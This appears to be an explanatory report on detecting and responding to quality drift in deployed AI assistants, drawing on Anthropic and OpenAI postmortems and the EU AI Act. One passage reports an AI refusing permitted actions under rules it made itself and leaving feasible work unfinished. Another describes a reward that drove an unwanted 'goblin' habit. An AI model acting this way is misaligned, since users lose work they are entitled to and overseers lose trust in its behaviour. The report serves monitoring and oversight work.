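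An average over all requests was a poor way to find the first bug, which initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the affected answers scored 20 points lower, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.16 points at first, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when the bug affected 16% of requests. Separate averages for each group of servers would have shown the full 20-point difference.

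The fault was much worse for users than the average suggests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a bad assistant for a whole session while others noticed nothing. An operator can look for this pattern by counting faults per user as well as per answer.

Anthropic responded with tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added ordinary code that checks for unexpected characters, which could have caught the most visible symptom without a judge or a reviewer.

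### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sometimes a real decline has no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which a team at OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. The company's main product statistics and its staff's experience had shown no problem. The team improved the feedback command so that reported conversations could be traced to the exact hardware they ran on, then examined more than 100 reports a day.

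It found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had also grown long enough for the software to replace their history with a summary, and tests showed that performance fell with each summary. This last problem came partly from a change in how people used the product, so reverting to an old version would not have fixed it.

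When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the complaints at first. Many employees were using a build meant for testing new features, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce a bug that caused forgetfulness. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

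Anthropic decided to have more employees use the exact public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. OpenAI had likewise moved its employees onto the public setup during the Codex investigation. Some users were not satisfied, and Fortune (2026) reports cancelled subscriptions and complaints that Anthropic had left users feeling "gaslit".

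Complaints about unfinished work followed in November 2026. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, says Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus suggested that in long sessions Claude sometimes follows rules it made itself so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take. The article also cites company tests in which Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. This is operability drift, but the tests do not show that it caused the users' complaints.

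In the GPT-4o case and both Claude cases, people noticed the problem before the companies' automated tests identified it. This is good evidence that user reports and human testers find faults that the tests miss, but not that the tests usually fail, because companies seldom publish a postmortem about an update that their tests stopped.

### Reading customers' conversations

In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. The company chose to build better tools for investigating submitted reports rather than weaken the rules.

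Reports from users are a good way to find causes because the user has chosen to share the conversation. In the November case, Arbus asked users to send the identifiers of sessions with unfinished tasks. But these reports can't replace a random audit, since people submit conversations because something went wrong.

Letting customers opt out of human review can also bias the audit. Suppose 30% opt out, and 6% of the answers they receive are faulty, compared with 3% for everyone else. Reviewers will measure a fault rate of 3%, while the true rate is 3.9%. The operator can run automated checks on the opted-out conversations if its privacy terms allow this, or at least compare the topics and lengths of the two groups' conversations.

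Removing personal details before review reduces the risk to customers but can also hide faults. A reviewer who sees a refund with the amount and order number blacked out can't tell whether it is correct. Replacing each name with a code and keeping the amounts preserves more evidence. Probes with invented customers avoid the problem, but they can't show what real customers are asking.

The choice of judge also affects privacy. Using a judge from another model family makes its errors somewhat more independent, but it may mean sending every customer's conversation to a second supplier. An operator unwilling to do that can run an openly published model on its own machines or send only a small sample to the outside judge.

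### Who receives an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the recipient can investigate it and has the authority to act. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that some health organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model.

The article describes a case in which human oversight corrected a misleading automated result. A hospital model that predicted which heart-failure patients would have to return passed its main statistical test, which measured how well it ranked patients by risk. The oversight committee checked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient and found that it was usually wrong.

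That model predicts numbers, so the case does not test an AI judge. Netflix combines an AI judge with weekly human ratings, which is closer to the designs above. According to IHI, most health organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and methods for monitoring systems that generate text are still developing.

For the support assistant, a sudden rise in unreadable replies or failed tool calls should go immediately to the engineer on duty. A change in what the assistant promises about refunds should also go to the returns manager, because the engineer may not know whether the policy has changed. If the anchors show that the judge's scoring has drifted, the alarm should go to whoever maintains the judge. Nobody should change the assistant in response until they have read some recent answers.

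### When to roll back

Rolling back to an earlier version is a sensible first response when quality fell soon after an update, the old version still works and the update brought no urgent improvement. The operator doesn't have to find the cause first. Anthropic reversed its change for Sonnet 4 in September 2025 even though it could not reproduce the third bug on that model.

A quick prompt change, like OpenAI's in the GPT-4o case, can limit harm while engineers prepare the rollback, but the operator needs to test the prompt change too. Anthropic's instruction to shorten replies was also a small prompt change, and it made Claude Code worse.

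A rollback restores the old behaviour only if it restores every part that affected it. Alenezi defines a configuration as the code, data, data transformations, model and prompt, together with the environment in which they run. An operator who restores last month's model but keeps this month's prompt creates a third version that nobody has tested. Restoring everything can also bring back old errors. If the shop has shortened its return period from 30 days since last month, restoring last month's documents will make the assistant promise 30 days again.

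Deciding the limits in advance makes it harder to explain away an alarm. The shop might roll back the update automatically if more than 5% of replies fail the format check for ten minutes, since code measures this almost without error. If faulty answers may be increasing, it could stop sending new customers to the updated version while reviewers read another 200 answers.

The repaired version then has to pass a test that Alenezi calls a validation gate before it is released. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that gets 5% or more of its answers wrong. With 600 labelled answers, it can allow no more than 20 faults. Even this $900 test would reject a version with the normal fault rate of 3% about 27% of the time. Gradual release is a practical compromise because the operator can collect more labels while the new version serves only a few customers.

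### How a response changes later data

A company's response to complaints can change how many it receives. Suppose customers report 1% of the assistant's 1,500 daily faults, or 15 a day. The shop then repairs half the faults and adds a prominent feedback button that raises the reporting rate to 3%. It now receives about 22 complaints a day from 750 faults. A manager who watches only the complaints would conclude that the repair had failed.

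Using ratings to train a model also changes what those ratings mean, as the GPT-4o update showed. The same applies to an AI judge's verdicts if the operator keeps revising the assistant's prompt until more answers pass. The revisions may be tailoring the answers to what the judge tends to pass, and only people who have not seen its verdicts can check whether the answers improved.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In training, the reward for sounding nerdy had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

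The habit then appeared in answers that did not use the personality. Some of the model's own outputs had become training examples, so later training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward and many of the affected examples from training. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training and also tended to mention goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them.

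Goblin metaphors are seldom harmful, but a support operator could spread a more serious error in the same way. If it takes examples for the next version from answers the judge approved, any mistake the judge missed can become more common. A person should check a random sample of these examples before the operator uses them. The operator also needs to record when it changes the feedback button, the judge or the examples, so that it doesn't later mistake the effects of those changes for drift.

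### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and continued monitoring of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. A shop's support assistant would normally not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system.

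Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

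Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a documented plan and in proportion to its risks. None of the three articles requires people to read every output or a set percentage of outputs. A random audit could supply part of the evidence, but it would not satisfy Article 14 if nobody could intervene.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

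An update also triggers a new assessment of a high-risk system if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act and the original assessment did not foresee it. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller updates are permitted without a new assessment but still affect how far users should rely on the system. They propose thresholds for which changes to disclose and to whom, since a doctor notified of every update will probably stop reading the notices. For example, a system that became less accurate for one group of patients might need no new assessment, but the doctors treating those patients would need to know.
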